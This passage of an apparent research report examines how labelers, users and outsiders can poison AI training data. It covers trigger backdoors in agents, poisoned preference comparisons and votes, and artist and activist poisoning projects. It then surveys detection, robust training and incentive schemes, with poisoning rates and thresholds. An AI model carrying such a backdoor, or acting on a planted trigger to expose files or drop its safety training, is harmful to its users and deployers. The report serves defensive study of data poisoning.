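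The next table shows the share of test requests on which the finished agent did this at least once in 32 tries. The trigger was ordinary text in the user's own request in one version, and an unusual string in material attached to the task in the other.

| Parameters | Trigger in the user's request | Trigger in attached material |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
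| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Counting an attack as successful if any of 32 tries works makes the fault look more reliable than it is. If all requests were equally vulnerable, the 92.7% result would mean a success rate of only about 8% per try. But an agent with thousands of users meets similar situations many times, and one success could be enough for a thief. The poisoned agents did their normal work about as well as clean ones, so an ordinary ability test wouldn't have revealed the problem.

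These experiments used roughly 500,000 poisoned documents, far more than 250. When Hu and colleagues used only 2,500 documents and the weaker trigger, the largest agent misbehaved on 1.4% of requests, compared with 20% at the full amount. They ran this test only once, but it suggests that a developer shouldn't assume that 250 documents could make an agent do something harmful, or that a few thousand are harmless.

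Other faults fade after fine-tuning on clean data. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) trained models to prefer one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. With 0.1% of the text poisoned, their largest model, at 1.3 billion parameters, favoured the chosen company 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did. Fine-tuning on clean data cut the difference to 2.6 points. In their smallest model, with 65 million parameters, the difference fell less, from 18.6 points to 7.4.

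Larger models kept less of the fault in this study but more of it in the one on agents, and nobody has established why. Clean fine-tuning may correct a general opinion more easily than a response to a trigger absent from the clean examples. The two teams also measured success differently, and all their models were small by current standards.

### Poisoned comparisons

Paid labelers contribute to a much smaller dataset than web authors do, and their work is used later in training. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, simulated labelers who preferred the more harmful answer whenever a trigger was present. Poisoning 212 comparisons, 0.5% of the total, cut the reward model's accuracy at identifying the safer answer from 75% to 44% when the trigger was present.

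The finished model was harder to corrupt, partly because the labelers couldn't judge its new answers directly. The trigger made it ignore its safety training only when about 5% of the comparisons were poisoned, or 3% if the fault concerned a single topic. The experiment assumed that the labelers wrote their own questions and that nobody checked their judgements.

Other early studies point to a similar range. In *RLHFPoison* (2023), at least 3% of the comparisons had to be poisoned to make a finished model's answers longer, and poisoning 1% failed. *Best-of-Venom* (2024) reports that 1,000 to 2,000 poisoned comparisons were enough to make a model mention a chosen company or other subject. *PoisonBench* (2024), a test of many models, poisoned 3% of one dataset and 5% of another, but these were amounts the researchers chose, not the smallest that would work.

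These studies poisoned the preference data, often the last human data a model learns from. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested poisoning at an earlier stage, a later one, or both. Poisoning 90 (2%) of the 4,500 examples of refusing harmful requests in their fine-tuning set made the model comply with over 90% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. But preference training on clean data then brought that rate close to zero.

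The table shows how the finished model behaves after training with the standard method, which uses a reward model, and with a direct method, which trains the model on the comparisons themselves.

| Refusal examples poisoned | Comparisons poisoned | Method | Harmful answers to the trigger |
|---:|---:|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0% | Direct | Almost none |
| 0% | 2% | Direct | 100% |
| 0.5% | 1% or less | Direct | Nearly 100% |
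| 2% | 0% | Reward model | Almost none |
| 0% | 5% | Reward model | Very few |
| 2% | 5% | Reward model | Many |

Clean training had apparently suppressed the fault without removing it, since a small amount of poison at the next stage could bring it back. A developer who tests each dataset separately may therefore conclude that both are safe when the combination isn't.

The fifth row seems to conflict with the 5% that worked in 2023. Rando and Tramèr included their poisoned conversations in fine-tuning too, although they say the method works without this. The models also differed, so 5% is better read as a rough guide than as a threshold.

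### Poisoned votes from users

Users can poison a model's training data by voting for false answers, even though they usually can't write the answers themselves. In *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues simulated a user who got a model to produce false statements and then approved them. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 pieces of feedback, 10% of them poisoned. This raised the share of multiple-choice tests in which the model chose a false claim about an invented animal from 5% to 65%.

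The number of poisoned votes again mattered more than their share. In a test with false financial news, 100 poisoned votes among 10,000 ordinary ones led the model to choose the false claim 73% of the time, up from 34% before any poisoning.

But poisoned votes influence a model's choice between two options much more easily than the answers it writes. When Hillel and colleagues asked open questions about the invented animal or the false news, the model mostly went back to its original answers. Even when half of 10,000 votes were poisoned, only 16% of its answers were false. Insecure code was the exception, appearing in 60% of the model's solutions after 200 poisoned votes. The model had probably seen code like that already, so the votes only had to make it prefer that code.

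The effect was much weaker with a second training method, and the researchers didn't test whether any of it survived later training. Commercial developers may also filter votes.

### Protests by artists and engineers

Artists were among the first to use altered data against AI developers. Glaze, which a team at the University of Chicago released in 2023, makes barely noticeable changes to a picture that interfere with a model's ability to copy the artist's style. It protects the artist, but an image generator that fails to copy one painter may otherwise work well.

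The same team's Nightshade, released in 2024, is meant to damage models. It alters pictures so that a model trained on them learns the wrong subject and might, for example, draw a cat when asked for a dog. The team reported that fewer than 100 altered pictures could corrupt how Stable Diffusion XL, a popular image generator, draws one subject. The number is small because, as with the 250 documents, the fault affects only a narrow part of what the model does.

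In 2025, researchers at Cambridge, the Technical University of Darmstadt and the University of Texas at San Antonio presented LightShed, a program that detects and removes such alterations. It detected pictures altered by Nightshade with 99.98% accuracy. The researchers described it as a warning that artists shouldn't rely on these tools, but a developer could use the same approach to clean its data. There is no public sign that Glaze or Nightshade has harmed an image generator in commercial use, although a developer might not announce it.

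Poison Fountain, a project that began in January 2026, targets AI in general. It asks website owners to add links to a supply of faulty computer code, in the hope that AI companies' programs will collect it. Landymore (2026) reports in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* that an unnamed source told The Register that the people behind the project work for major US AI companies. They believe machine intelligence threatens humanity, and they write on their website that "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems".

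That goal requires a lot of data. For a model that trains on 10 trillion tokens, 1% would be 100 billion tokens, or about 60 million documents of the length used in the 250-document experiment. Poison Fountain promises an almost endless supply, but the data can only damage a model if website owners publish it and developers collect it without filtering it out. Landymore wrote that it wasn't clear how many sites would take part. No model is publicly known to have been damaged by it.

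Some apparent successes probably did not involve training. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026), an article about coordinated efforts to feed false information to AI, describes r/poison, a Reddit group with 46,000 followers. One of these efforts led DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to report that Donald Trump had died of rabies. The security blog post *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who published a page naming himself the best hot-dog eater among technology reporters and found leading chatbots repeating the claim within 24 hours.

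Developers don't retrain their models that quickly, so the chatbots had almost certainly found the page through a web search and summarised it. The false answer can still mislead people, but it may disappear as soon as the page is taken down or the search system filters it out.

### What could a labeler, a group or an outsider achieve?

In a hypothetical project where 500 labelers contribute equally, each one supplies 0.2% of the comparisons. The table applies the shares from the experiments to this project.

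| Effect | Share of comparisons | Labelers needed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Mislead the reward model when a trigger appears | 0.5% | 3 |
| Plant a fault in the finished model, direct method | 2% | 10 |
| Plant a fault in the finished model, reward model | About 5% or more | 25 or more |
| Halve the gap in the reward model's scores | 16–33% | About 80 to 165 |

The contractor who told Cox that choosing bad answers probably made little difference was probably right, because a single labeler on a project like this could hardly make the model worse in general. She might have more influence on a project with only ten specialists, where she would supply a tenth of the data. She could also write enough demonstrations to plant a narrow fault during fine-tuning, though later preference training on clean data might suppress it.

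A group could do much more damage than one person, especially if some members wrote demonstrations and others compared answers. But they would have to agree on which fault to introduce and keep it secret, and each would leave a record under their own account.

An outside author has no account to lose but can't be sure her writing will reach a model. Graf and colleagues simulated adding text to public comment sections across the web and estimated that about 0.13% of attempted pages would end up in a training set. At that rate, getting 250 documents in would take attempts on roughly 190,000 pages. An automated campaign might manage this, but a single protester with a blog wouldn't. The researchers didn't post anything on real sites, where spam controls could make the true rate lower.

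### When the harm reaches users

If poisoned data makes a model generally worse, the developer will probably notice during testing. The developer then pays to find the bad data and perhaps retrain the model, but users may never encounter the damaged version. Narrow faults are more dangerous to the public because the model passes its usual tests and the developer releases it.

The harm depends on what triggers the fault and what the model can do. If a secret phrase makes a chatbot write gibberish, hardly anyone will see it. If the trigger appears in ordinary requests and the model writes software, its customers could end up with insecure programs without anyone attacking them directly. An agent that can run commands might expose a user's files before the user reads its answer.

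A worker who plants a fault in a model can't easily limit the harm to the company she is angry with. Suppose a nurse who labels medical answers teaches a model to recommend the wrong dose of one drug. Her employer might lose a contract, but a patient who takes that dose could be seriously hurt. A hidden fault also gives her no bargaining power until she reveals it, and by then other people may already be relying on the model.

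## How can deliberately bad data be found and kept out of a model?

Developers can test workers on questions with known answers and compare them with their colleagues. Together, these checks can catch most people who spoil a large part of their work. Both usually miss someone who spoils only one rare topic, and both flag some honest workers. Checking the data also cannot reveal a skill that a worker never showed.

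### Checking who is doing the work

To join Scale AI's Outlier platform, a contributor must provide a name, address, phone number, identification and tax details. Checks like these make it harder for one person to vote several times under different names or to return after a ban.

Identity checks don't stop people from selling accounts. Reporters using false names for AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* found a trade on Facebook and WhatsApp in verified accounts from richer countries, where Outlier pays more. A real resident passes the identity check, someone elsewhere does the work, and the two split the pay. One dealer said he prepared ten new accounts a day. Another man complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his, so the company does catch some. Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that it verifies every contributor and monitors behaviour for signs of fraud.

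Internet addresses are another clue. In the basic version of Xu and Malkin's survey, 40.8% of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related addresses, compared with none of the Prolific participants. One group may have been behind many accounts, but people in the same office or household can also have related addresses.

Identity checks require workers to give up some privacy. They don't measure the quality of the work, so a saboteur who works under her own name passes them all.

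### Gold questions

A gold question is a task with a known answer, mixed into the work to measure a labeler's accuracy. Suppose honest labelers err on 10% of items and a saboteur errs on 30%. The developer gives each person 50 gold questions and flags anyone who gets 10 or more wrong. An honest labeler will make about 5 errors and the saboteur about 15, but luck can move either of them across the limit. If p is a labeler's error rate, her chance of being flagged is the sum, for every x from 10 to 50, of

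C(50, x) × p^x × (1 − p)^(50 − x),

where C(50, x) is the number of ways to choose which x answers are wrong. This comes to about 96% for the saboteur and 2.5% for an honest labeler. The table shows how the result changes with the number of questions.

| Gold questions | Errors needed for a flag | Saboteurs flagged | Honest labelers flagged |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 3 | 62% | 7% |
| 50 | 10 | 96% | 2.5% |
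| 100 | 20 | 99% | 0.2% |

Even a small rate of false alarms matters when saboteurs are rare. If 10 of a project's 500 labelers are saboteurs, the test with 50 questions will flag nine or ten of them, along with about 12 honest labelers. The developer can then give everyone who was flagged another 50 questions. About nine saboteurs will fail again, and probably no honest labelers will.

The main cost of test questions with known answers is paying labelers for answers the developer already has, 25,000 of them in this project. Someone also has to choose the questions. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, recommend using between a few tens and a hundred. The answers must be certain, because a wrong answer to a question on which careful people disagree doesn't show that the labeler did bad work. The questions must also look like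 ordinary work, or labelers will recognize them and take care only with those.

Clear-cut preference comparisons are hard to find by hand, so the researchers used a reward model to select those it predicted with the most confidence. In most of the six datasets they examined, the model agreed with people on more than 90% of the top tenth of comparisons ranked by confidence. They then tested the method with 90 labelers on Prolific. Some got realistic gold questions selected this way, while others got obvious checks, such as an instruction to select the first option. Mistakes on the gold questions were a better sign that a labeler would do badly on the rest of the work than mistakes on the obvious checks.

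A saboteur can avoid detection by doing less damage. If she gets 15% of items wrong instead of 30%, the 50-question test catches her only about 21% of the time. Labelers who compare notes may also recognise gold questions that the developer reuses.

A labeler who poisons a single rare topic is even harder to catch. Suppose she answers every question about one drug wrongly, the drug comes up in 1% of items, and she is as accurate as her colleagues on everything else. The test would flag her about 4% of the time, hardly more often than an honest labeler. A developer who guessed that someone might target this drug could catch her at once with 50 gold questions about it, but there may be thousands of topics to guard.

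### Comparing labelers with one another

Taking the majority answer from several labelers requires no gold questions, but it multiplies the cost of every label.

If three honest labelers each err independently on 10% of items, the majority is wrong when at least two of them err, which has a probability of 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%. If one of the three always answers wrongly, the majority is right only when both of the others are, so it is wrong 19% of the time. If two always answer wrongly, the majority is always wrong. Adding labelers helps, as the table shows for items with two possible answers.

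| Saboteurs | Wrong majority, three labelers | Wrong majority, five labelers |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 2.8% | 0.9% |
| 1 | 19% | 5.2% |
| 2 | 100% | 27% |

Saboteurs rarely label the same item when the developer assigns items at random. If 10 of 500 labelers are saboteurs and each item goes to three labelers, at least two of the three will be saboteurs on only about one item in a thousand. Saboteurs can share items far more often if labelers choose their own tasks or if only a few specialists can do the work.

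Agreement is less informative when there is no right answer. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied how many of a labeler's preference comparisons an expert would have to repeat to tell whether the labeler was working carefully. The number was between 100 and 500 on three of four datasets. A labeler might do 1,000 comparisons a week, so the expert would have to redo a substantial part of that week's work.

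Their model explains why it takes so many. Suppose a labeler judges a share η of items carefully and guesses the rest. She agrees with the expert with probability

(1 + c × η) / 2,

where c measures how strongly careful people and the expert tend to prefer the same answers. If most comparisons are close, c might be 0.2. A labeler who is always careful then agrees with the expert 60% of the time, and one who guesses a fifth of her answers agrees 58% of the time. It takes a lot of comparisons to detect a difference of two percentage points. If c is 0.9, the figures are 95% and 86%.

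A cheaper check is to show the same labeler an item twice. People disagree with themselves less often than with each other. If a careful labeler repeats her answer 95% of the time, one who guesses a fifth of her answers repeats hers 86% of the time. The check is suited to finding tired or careless labelers, the people Liu and colleagues had in mind. It wouldn't catch a saboteur who always chooses the worse answer, because her answers would be consistent.

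### Estimating each labeler's reliability

A simple majority vote gives everyone equal weight. In 1979, Dawid and Skene proposed giving more weight to reliable people. They wanted to recover patients' true answers from recorded ones. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls their method a workhorse of crowdsourced labeling.

The method treats each item's true label as unknown. As *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) explains, it describes each labeler with a confusion matrix, a table of how likely she is to give each answer for each possible true label. A perfect labeler's matrix has no errors in it. The software estimates the labels and the matrices together:

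1. It starts with a guess at each item's true label, such as the majority answer.
2. It compares each labeler's answers with these guesses to estimate her confusion matrix.
3. It uses the matrices to recalculate the probability of each possible label for every item.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.

In step 3, the probability that an item's true label is k is proportional to

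π_k × θ_1(z_1 | k) × θ_2(z_2 | k) × …,

where π_k is how common label k is, z_m is the answer that labeler m gave, and θ_m(z_m | k) is the probability that she gives this answer when the true label is k.

Take the panel of two honest labelers and one saboteur who always answers wrongly, and suppose half of the comments they label are abusive. Majority voting gets 19% of the labels wrong. Judged against these majority answers, each honest labeler appears to be right 91% of the time and the saboteur 19%.

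When one honest labeler correctly marks a comment as abusive and the other mistakenly marks it as harmless, the saboteur also marks it as harmless, so the majority vote is wrong. In step 3, the two honest labelers cancel out because they seem equally reliable. The saboteur is usually wrong, so her answer counts as evidence that the comment is abusive, with a probability of 81%. This makes a labeler who always lies nearly as useful to the method as one who is always right. After this first round, the most probable label is wrong for only 1% of comments, those where both honest labelers erred.

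The method fails if saboteurs form the majority. If two of three labelers always answer wrongly, it rates them as reliable and the honest labeler as unreliable. Gold questions can prevent this by giving the software some true labels to start from. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used 400 human labels in this way to combine the judgements of two AI classifiers.

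The method is also weak because it assumes that labelers make errors independently. *Fast Dawid-Skene* (2018) defends this assumption by arguing that online labelers generally don't know or influence one another, but people in an organised protest do, and labelers who use the same chatbot will repeat its mistakes. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) points out that the standard model also assumes each person's behaviour stays constant. Someone who works honestly for months before starting to spoil labels, or who spoils only one topic, will look fairly reliable on average.

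Hard items can also make a good labeler look bad if she happens to get many of them. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes a variant called GLAD that accounts for this. It sets the chance of a correct label at 1 / (1 + e^(−ab)), where a is the labeler's ability and b is how easy the item is. If a is negative, the labeler is wrong more often than right.

### AI models that check people's labels

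Developers can use an AI model to search for bad labels without asking more people to check them. In a method called confident learning, they train a model on one part of the data and use it to predict the labels in another. If the model confidently predicts a different label from the one a person gave, they treat the item as suspect. *Data filtering methods for training language models* (2026) cites a study by Northcutt and others that found errors in an average of 3.4% of labels in ten popular test sets.

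*Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) examined parts of two datasets used to test whether models can translate English sentences into formal logic. People checked 275 items from one and 100 from the other, and found errors in about 42% of each sample. When the researchers graded leading models against the corrected answers, the models' accuracy rose by 11 to 23 percentage points. The researchers also built a system in which an AI model picks out the items most likely to be wrong, so that people spend their time on those.

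Nobody suggests that these errors were deliberate, but a saboteur's errors could easily go unnoticed in a dataset where honest people got two in five items wrong.

*SAFER* (2025) identifies features inside a reward model that are linked to safety, then uses them to find preference comparisons that are likely to be bad or to have an unusually large effect.

A model trained on poisoned data may classify the poison as normal. If everyone who labels a topic gives the same false answer, confident learning has no correct examples to predict from. Checks by AI can also shift people's labels towards the AI's opinions, as a model's suggestions did in the experiment with 410 people described earlier.

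### Spotting machine-written answers

When a labeler's job is to write text, developers often look for signs that a chatbot wrote it instead. Records of how someone typed an answer can be more useful than the answer. Xu and Malkin flagged people who had both copied text out of their survey and pasted text in from elsewhere, as well as people who had pasted in at least one passage for every open question. They also flagged anyone who admitted using a chatbot.

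Two people also rated the answers by eye. They accepted 11 of the flagged participants as genuine and suspected six others. The researchers couldn't check which judgments were right, because they didn't know for certain who had used a chatbot.

Speed was a poor sign of chatbot use. The flagged participants took about ten minutes, compared with six for everyone else, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. Yet in Velutharambath and colleagues' survey, 28 of the 44 researchers who had seen signs of chatbot use listed unusually fast work as one of them.

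Xu and Malkin had more success with an odd question, which asked participants whom they would like to have dinner with. Of the 46 flagged participants, 16 named a scientist or technologist, often Alan Turing or Leonardo da Vinci, while only one of the other participants did. A question like this probably stops working once people know about it.

Preventing people from pasting text on Mechanical Turk apparently led some of them to do bad work instead of using a chatbot. The researchers estimated that at least 27.5% of participants may still have used a chatbot and that 29.4% gave poor answers, such as "yes" to an open question or something unrelated.

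Detection software works best on longer passages written entirely by a chatbot. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) tested two commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, on abstracts of academic papers. The table shows their results for 306 abstracts from 2013 to 2015, before chatbots could have written them, and for new versions made with an AI model.

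| Text | Flagged by Pangram | Flagged by GPTZero |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original abstract | 0% | 0% |
| Abstract that an AI model reworded | 64% | 38% |
| New abstract that an AI model wrote from the article | 97% | 84% |
| AI versions after software disguised them | 1.5% | 4% |

*Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested the same two detectors on 200 human texts and a set of AI texts and found no errors. But the detectors will probably miss a chatbot's work if someone disguises it, and they may flag an answer that someone wrote herself and then asked a chatbot to reword. An employer therefore can't use them to determine who did the thinking.

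Detectors of AI-generated text are little use against sabotage. A worker who chooses between two answers may write no text to examine, and bad answers that a saboteur writes herself will pass as human-written.

### Tracing a fault to its source

A developer who notices a fault in a finished model may want to know which training examples caused it. The direct test is to retrain the model without some of the examples. Methods that estimate the answer without retraining, and so take less computation, are called training data attribution. One common approach calculates how each example would change the model's internal settings, and which changes would make the faulty answer more likely. An example gets a high score if it would change the settings in a similar direction.

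Researchers usually test these methods on faults they planted themselves, so they know which examples are bad. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025), for instance, mixed a small set of harmful or poisoned examples into a large clean set and measured how high each method ranked the bad ones.

Reinforcement learning makes tracing harder, because the model learns from its own attempts. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) taught a small language model to answer one nonsense word with another, partly by rewarding it when it did so. In an earlier, closely matched version of the experiment, he removed the rewarded attempts and retrained the model, and the behaviour's frequency fell by 15 to 35 percentage points. Removing the same number of other attempts had no effect.

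The tracing methods found the period when the model was learning, but not the attempts that taught it the fault. About 40% of the attempts they singled out had received the extra reward, compared with 9% expected by chance. However, a control that ignored the behaviour and picked the training steps that changed the model most did about as well. When attempts were scored individually, the results varied from one run to the next and were sometimes no better than chance.

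How a developer describes the fault also affects the result. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026), some training examples had wrong answers and others had reasons that didn't match the answer. The description that worked best for finding one kind was not the best for finding the other. According to earlier studies cited in *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), a high score may not predict what happens when the developer deletes an example.

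This makes tracing weak evidence against a particular worker. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports their claim. A company could do this to blame a labeler, or a labeler to exaggerate what her data is worth.

Searching for a person by retraining is more reliable but expensive. If one of 500 labelers planted a fault alone, the developer could retrain on half of the labelers' data, see whether the fault remains, and keep halving the list of suspects. About nine retrainings would identify the labeler. The search can fail if several people planted the fault together, because each half may contain too little of their data to reproduce it. The developer must also know that the fault exists before starting, and may not if it appears only after a secret phrase.

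### Training that tolerates bad data

A developer can limit the harm from bad examples without finding every one. One simple way is to take the median of several ratings. For language models, *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) proposes removing a set number of the preference comparisons with the greatest impact and training on the rest. A gentler version keeps all the comparisons but gives less weight to those with the greatest impact.

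A developer who filters out the comparisons with the most influence on a model has to guess how many to remove. Some of them may be honest comparisons about rare subjects. Suppose 100 of 100,000 comparisons concern an unusual disease, and the model has no other training data on it. Removing the most influential 0.5% could eliminate all 100.

Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, prove a limit on the damage in a simplified setting, where a saboteur reverses at most C of N comparisons. Leaving out smaller terms, the total loss from imperfect choices is at most about

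a × √N + b × C,

where a and b depend on the task. The first part is the ordinary cost of learning, and the second is the cost of the reversed comparisons. Dividing by N gives an average loss of a/√N + bC/N. If the saboteur reverses 100 comparisons in total, her effect on this average fades as honest data accumulates. If she always reverses 1% of them, it doesn't fade.

A limit on the average loss gives little protection against a backdoor like the one in the 250-document experiment, which changed the model's response to a single phrase. Robust training therefore protects best against people who try to make a model worse in general, who would need a large share of the data even without it.

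### Filtering recorded work

Demonstrations need different checks, since two people can do the same task well in different ways. Developers can often judge a recorded demonstration by its outcome. For example, if a recording of someone filing an expense claim ends with the wrong total, they discard it without having to work out whether the worker was careless or malicious. This removes many bad demonstrations with little effort.

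Checking the final result doesn't remove pointless steps that still lead to a correct claim, and some faults show up only later. If a programmer records herself writing code that works but contains a security hole, the code may pass every test the AI developer thought to run.

Withheld skill is the hardest to detect because nothing in the recording is wrong. When a call-centre agent only follows the script, the developer would need to know that she could have done better. Her earlier results might show this, but a new employee has none, and an experienced one may be doing worse because her calls have become harder. The developer could instead compare several experts on the same difficult case, but this fails if all of them hold back.

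### What the checks cost honest workers

A labeler with an unusual opinion can look like a saboteur. Suppose 20% of labelers hold a minority view about which jokes are offensive. If panels are chosen at random, that view wins the majority in about 10% of panels of three and about 6% of panels of five. Taking the majority answer therefore reduces the minority's share of the labels, and adding labelers to improve accuracy reduces it further.

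Gold questions can also wrongly flag careful labelers who disagree with the official answers. If a careful labeler disagrees on about one gold question in nine, her apparent error rate rises from 10% to 20%, and the 50-question test flags her about 56% of the time.

Removing unreliable labelers can also change what a model learns about right and wrong. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed labelers whose answers were highly inconsistent, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful reversed for 18.6% of prompts. This doesn't show which verdict was right. Their paper, *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argues that many inconsistent answers aren't real preferences, and that developers should check for this before combining answers. But whoever sets the limit for inconsistency also decides some of the model's values.

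AI-text detectors also wrongly flag some groups of writers more often than others. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 publicly available detectors on academic texts that non-native English speakers had written before ChatGPT existed. One detector flagged none of the texts and another flagged all of them. After a professional editor improved the English, some detectors scored the texts as more likely to be AI-written and others as less likely. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) describes earlier research in which several detectors often wrongly flagged English-test essays by Chinese students, but rarely flagged native speakers' work.

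Detectors have also reportedly misjudged autistic people's writing, though *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) describes the evidence as anecdotal. It points out that a plagiarism checker can show the copied passage, while an AI detector gives only a verdict and a score. An accused labeler therefore has nothing specific to rebut.

The better commercial detectors misjudge human writing far less often, but even rare errors add up over many answers. If a detector wrongly flags a random 1% of human-written answers, a labeler who writes 100 answers has a 63% chance of being falsely flagged at least once. Cox found that reviewers of OpenAI contractors' work aren't allowed to use detectors. Their instructions call the tools unreliable and tell them to "judge the overall pattern, not one clue".

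Many academic researchers punish workers on weaker grounds. Of the 44 researchers in Velutharambath and colleagues' survey who had seen signs of chatbot use, 17 had blocked workers and seven had withheld pay. 404 Media reported that some Mechanical Turk workers who were locked out of their accounts couldn't withdraw money they had already earned.

### Combining the checks

A developer can make up for some of each method's weaknesses by combining several. Before work starts, it can verify accounts, assign items at random and record who supplied every label. During the work, it can give each person about 50 gold questions, with extra ones on topics where a mistake would be dangerous. If only a few specialists cover a topic, it can ask an outside expert to review a sample of their work. It also has to test the finished model, because Sanderson and colleagues showed that small amounts of poison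 in two datasets can together cause a fault that neither causes alone.

Excluding someone's data requires less proof than dismissing them. In the project with 500 labelers, the first test flagged about 22 people, 12 of whom were honest. Excluding all their labels would remove 4.4% of the developer's data. On the learning curve used earlier, with β at 0.3, this would increase the model's avoidable error by about 1%. Dismissing all 22 would put the 12 honest ones out of work. The developer can exclude the labels at once, pay everyone, and wait for a second test and the labelers' explanations before deciding what to do about the people flagged. The developer should be slower to exclude data from the only people who know a subject or hold a particular view.

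If a fault turns up after training, the developer first has to prevent further harm by withdrawing the model or switching off the affected function. The developer can then examine everything the suspected accounts supplied, including work that passed earlier checks. Further training on clean data may only hide the fault, so it is safer to retrain from a copy of the model saved before the bad data was introduced. If the bad examples were the only ones on their topic, someone has to write correct replacements, or the new model will have no examples of that topic to learn from. The developer also has to find out what the faulty model did while people were using it, because retraining won't undo actions it has already taken, such as sending a payment.

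## What would give people a reason to contribute honestly?

A developer can make careful work pay better than careless work, even when nobody knows the right answers. Workers would also have less reason to withhold their data if they owned it and bargained over it together. But pay is unlikely to sway someone who wants the model to fail, and there is little evidence yet on how shared ownership would work.

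### Paying for answers that nobody can check

Suppose a company pays people to label comments as safe or unsafe, and 90% of the comments are safe. Honest labelers read every comment and get 10% of them wrong.

The company could pay a labeler each time her answer matches a colleague's. Two honest labelers would match on 82% of comments, because both are right on 81% and both are wrong on 1%. But a labeler who marked everything "safe" without reading it would match an honest colleague just as often. If both labelers did this, they would match every time.

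Peer prediction is a way of paying people for honest answers by comparing them with other people's answers, without knowing which are correct. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, proposed a rule under which blind agreement earns nothing. In its simplest version, the company works out a labeler's pay for a comment in two steps:

1. It compares her answer with a colleague's answer on the same comment, and adds 1 if they match.
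2. It compares her answer on a second comment with the colleague's answer on a third, and subtracts 1 if they match.

The second step cancels out the matches that would happen even if neither labeler had read anything. Honest labelers match more often on the same comment than on different ones because both are responding to the same text. Each answers "safe" 82% of the time, so their answers on different comments match with probability 0.82² + 0.18², or about 70.5%. An honest labeler therefore earns about 0.115 per comment on average.

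| What both labelers do | Match on the same comment | Match on different comments | Average pay |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Read carefully and answer honestly | 82% | 70.5% | 0.115 |
| Always answer "safe" | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Answer "safe" at random 90% of the time | 82% | 82% | 0 |
| Read carefully and reverse every answer | 82% | 70.5% | 0.115 |
| Copy one chatbot that errs on 10% of comments | 100% | 70.5% | 0.295 |

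More generally, if a share r of the comments is safe, and the two labelers are right with probabilities p and q, each earns an average of

2 × r × (1 − r) × (2p − 1) × (2q − 1).

Someone who guesses is right half the time and earns nothing. Someone who is right 70% of the time earns half as much as an honest labeler in the example. The company multiplies these amounts by a sum large enough to make careful reading worth the effort. That sum has to be larger when one answer is rare. If only 1% of comments were unsafe, honest work would earn about 0.013 before multiplying, so the sum would have to be nine times as large.

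Dasgupta and Ghosh proved that careful, honest work is an equilibrium under this rule, and that no other equilibrium pays more. Their proof covers questions with two possible answers, one of them correct. It also assumes that labelers make errors independently and don't know whose answers the company will compare with theirs. Labelers who copy the same chatbot don't make errors independently. In the table, they earn more than twice as much as honest labelers, although the chatbot is no more accurate than the honest labelers are. A company that paid people this way would still need to look for copied answers.

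### When the damage is worth more than the pay

A saboteur who works alone does lose money under this rule. Suppose the company pays $1 for each unit in the table. Over 1,000 comments, an honest labeler earns about $115. Someone who reverses all her answers while her colleagues stay honest would end up with about −$115, so sabotage costs her about $230. That loss might have deterred the contractor who told Cox about choosing the worst answers on purpose, but it probably wouldn't deter someone who believes that the finished model will end her career.

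Narrow sabotage costs the labeler far less. If she reverses a random 1% of her answers, she loses only about $2.30. Gold questions, which check labelers against known answers, also do little to deter sabotage on this scale.

Labelers can avoid the penalty as a group. If they all reverse their answers, they earn as much as they would by being honest, and the company receives labels that are wrong 90% of the time. Dasgupta and Ghosh showed that the company can prevent this if there is even a small chance that a trusted labeler will also answer each question. Answering carefully and honestly is then essentially the only equilibrium, even if the company doesn't know who the trusted labeler is. This helps with people who want to be paid, but saboteurs who don't care about money can still coordinate.

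In *Information Elicitation from Rowdy Crowds* (2021), Schoenebeck, Yu and Zhang observe that people with an outside reason to sabotage a project are unlikely to respond to pay, and that earlier payment rules offer no guarantee when such people take part. Under their method, a labeler's pay depends on how much her answers reveal about other people's answers, which the company estimates in a way that tolerates some false data. This keeps honesty worthwhile for everyone else, who might otherwise copy the saboteurs' answers to get paid, but it doesn't make the saboteurs honest. The method can handle only a limited share of colluders, and one of the proofs it draws on applies only if at most one batch of data in 900 is corrupt.

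The share of saboteurs that a payment rule can withstand also depends on how accurate the honest contributors are. *Incentives for Federated Learning* (2020) studies a setting where people submit trained models instead of single answers, and an organiser pays them by comparing their submissions. Suppose the best possible model would err on 5% of each type of case, and the honest contributors' models err on 10%. Honesty is then still the best choice for everyone else as long as saboteurs make up less than about 47% of contributors. If the honest models err on 30% of cases, the limit falls to about 31%.

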